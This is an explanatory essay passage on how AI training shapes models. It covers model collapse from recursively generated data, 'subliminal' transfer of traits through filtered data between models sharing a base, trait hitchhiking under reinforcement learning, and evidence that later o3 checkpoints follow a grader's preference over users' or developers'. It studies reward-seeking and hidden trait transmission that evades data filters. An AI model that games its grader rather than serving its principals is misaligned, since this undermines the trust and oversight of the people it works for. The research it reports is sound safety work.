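Researchers have followed the whole loop in the laboratory, mostly with prose. In the best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

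Rare forms can vanish even if each model reproduces its training data without bias. If a coding idiom has share p and the next model trains on n independent examples, the chance that the idiom is missing is:

P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

An idiom that appears once in a thousand examples has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, the next model can't learn it from the data, so chance alone steadily reduces variety. Real training sets are so large that this matters only for very rare idioms.

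A preference for the likelier option changes an idiom's share much faster. The earlier formula for conformist copying, with exponent α, also describes a model choosing between two options at a temperature of 1/α. The table tracks an idiom that starts with a 10% share when α is 1.2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.83. In the second and third rows, every training set includes some human code, in which the idiom's share stays at 10%.

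| Human code in each training set | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

A little human code keeps the idiom from disappearing but does not restore its original share. The calculation assumes that people keep writing code as they did before. If they start writing code like the models do, human code will lose the idiom too.

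Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the data in every round, whereas old code usually stays on GitHub. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but the decline levelled off when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the human originals. In their simplest mathematical case, replacement adds the same amount of error in every generation, but with accumulation the additions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first.

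Filtering slowed convergence in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Code can be filtered more reliably than prose because a developer can run it and discard what fails. But filtering cannot bring back a correct idiom that models have stopped writing.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering also relies on a reader or a program to find the unwanted trait in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can fail. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning after the researchers had filtered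 out references to those traits.

The effect depended on both models having the same base model, and so starting from the same weights. When the base models differed, the trait generally did not pass from one to the other, so the numbers did not encode it in a form that any model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change d, and a matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by Jd. A student that takes one small training step to match those outputs changes its weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's change is:

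d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The result covers a single small step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait will pass to the student in full training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) later questioned how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that they and others also found it in two small open models. The study concentrated on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

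The shared-base condition limits the risk from published code. Code from one company's agent should not pass hidden traits to another company's model, or to a successor that the same company trains from scratch. The risk remains when a developer fine-tunes several versions of one base model on code that earlier versions wrote. Any model can learn visible habits, such as a favourite library or a missing security check, from the code itself, even without a shared base.

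### Traits that rise with reward

Reading code is only part of how coding models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level of any trait then changes according to the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

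change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is how many times as likely the output is after a training step as before. The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It raises the average of s if the outputs that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The second term is the average change in each output's own trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a program with a bounds check has one whichever version of the model wrote it.

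Suppose 40% of a model's programs use long names, and these pass their tests 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If a training step makes every passing program 1.1 times as likely and reduces the probabilities of failing ones by a common factor to compensate, the share of programs with long names rises to 40.9%. If every later step multiplied the odds of long names by the same factor, the share would reach 82% after 50 steps, even though the tests don't check names. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, the same process by which a skill spreads because it is in a popular catalogue.

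The first test of the equation used a small artificial system with 8,192 possible prompt-and-answer pairs, where everything could be calculated exactly. A trait that was not part of the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with answer quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread. The second test trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the reward depended only on correctness. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

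This match confirms the accounting more than it explains the behaviour, because the equation must hold, apart from sampling error, given the model before and after a step. A developer can't use the equation to predict which traits will be correlated with reward.

### A prediction about varied training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to identify those pressures. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, gives a quantitative account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what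 its grader will reward and acts accordingly.

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, presents a toy model with a similar prediction. Let p be the chance that a model reasons about reward on a given attempt, r its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Then:

expected reward = p · r + (1 − p) · l

Training raises p as long as r is greater than l, but it also improves whichever skill the model is using. When p is tiny, nearly all the practice goes to the task-specific skills. They may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, which would remove the pressure towards it.

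Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking if it transfers between tasks and the specific skills don't. If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each specific skill gets 100 steps of practice. With 100 kinds of task, each skill gets only 10, while reward-seeking still benefits from all 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task it takes for it to prevail.

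*Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach. One reader objected that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that transfers between tasks, since arithmetic does too. In coding agents, varied training could likewise strengthen a habit of reading error messages carefully, if the habit raises the score.

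Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. This is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about task variety, which would require runs of equal length with different numbers of tasks. These versions differed in how long they had trained.
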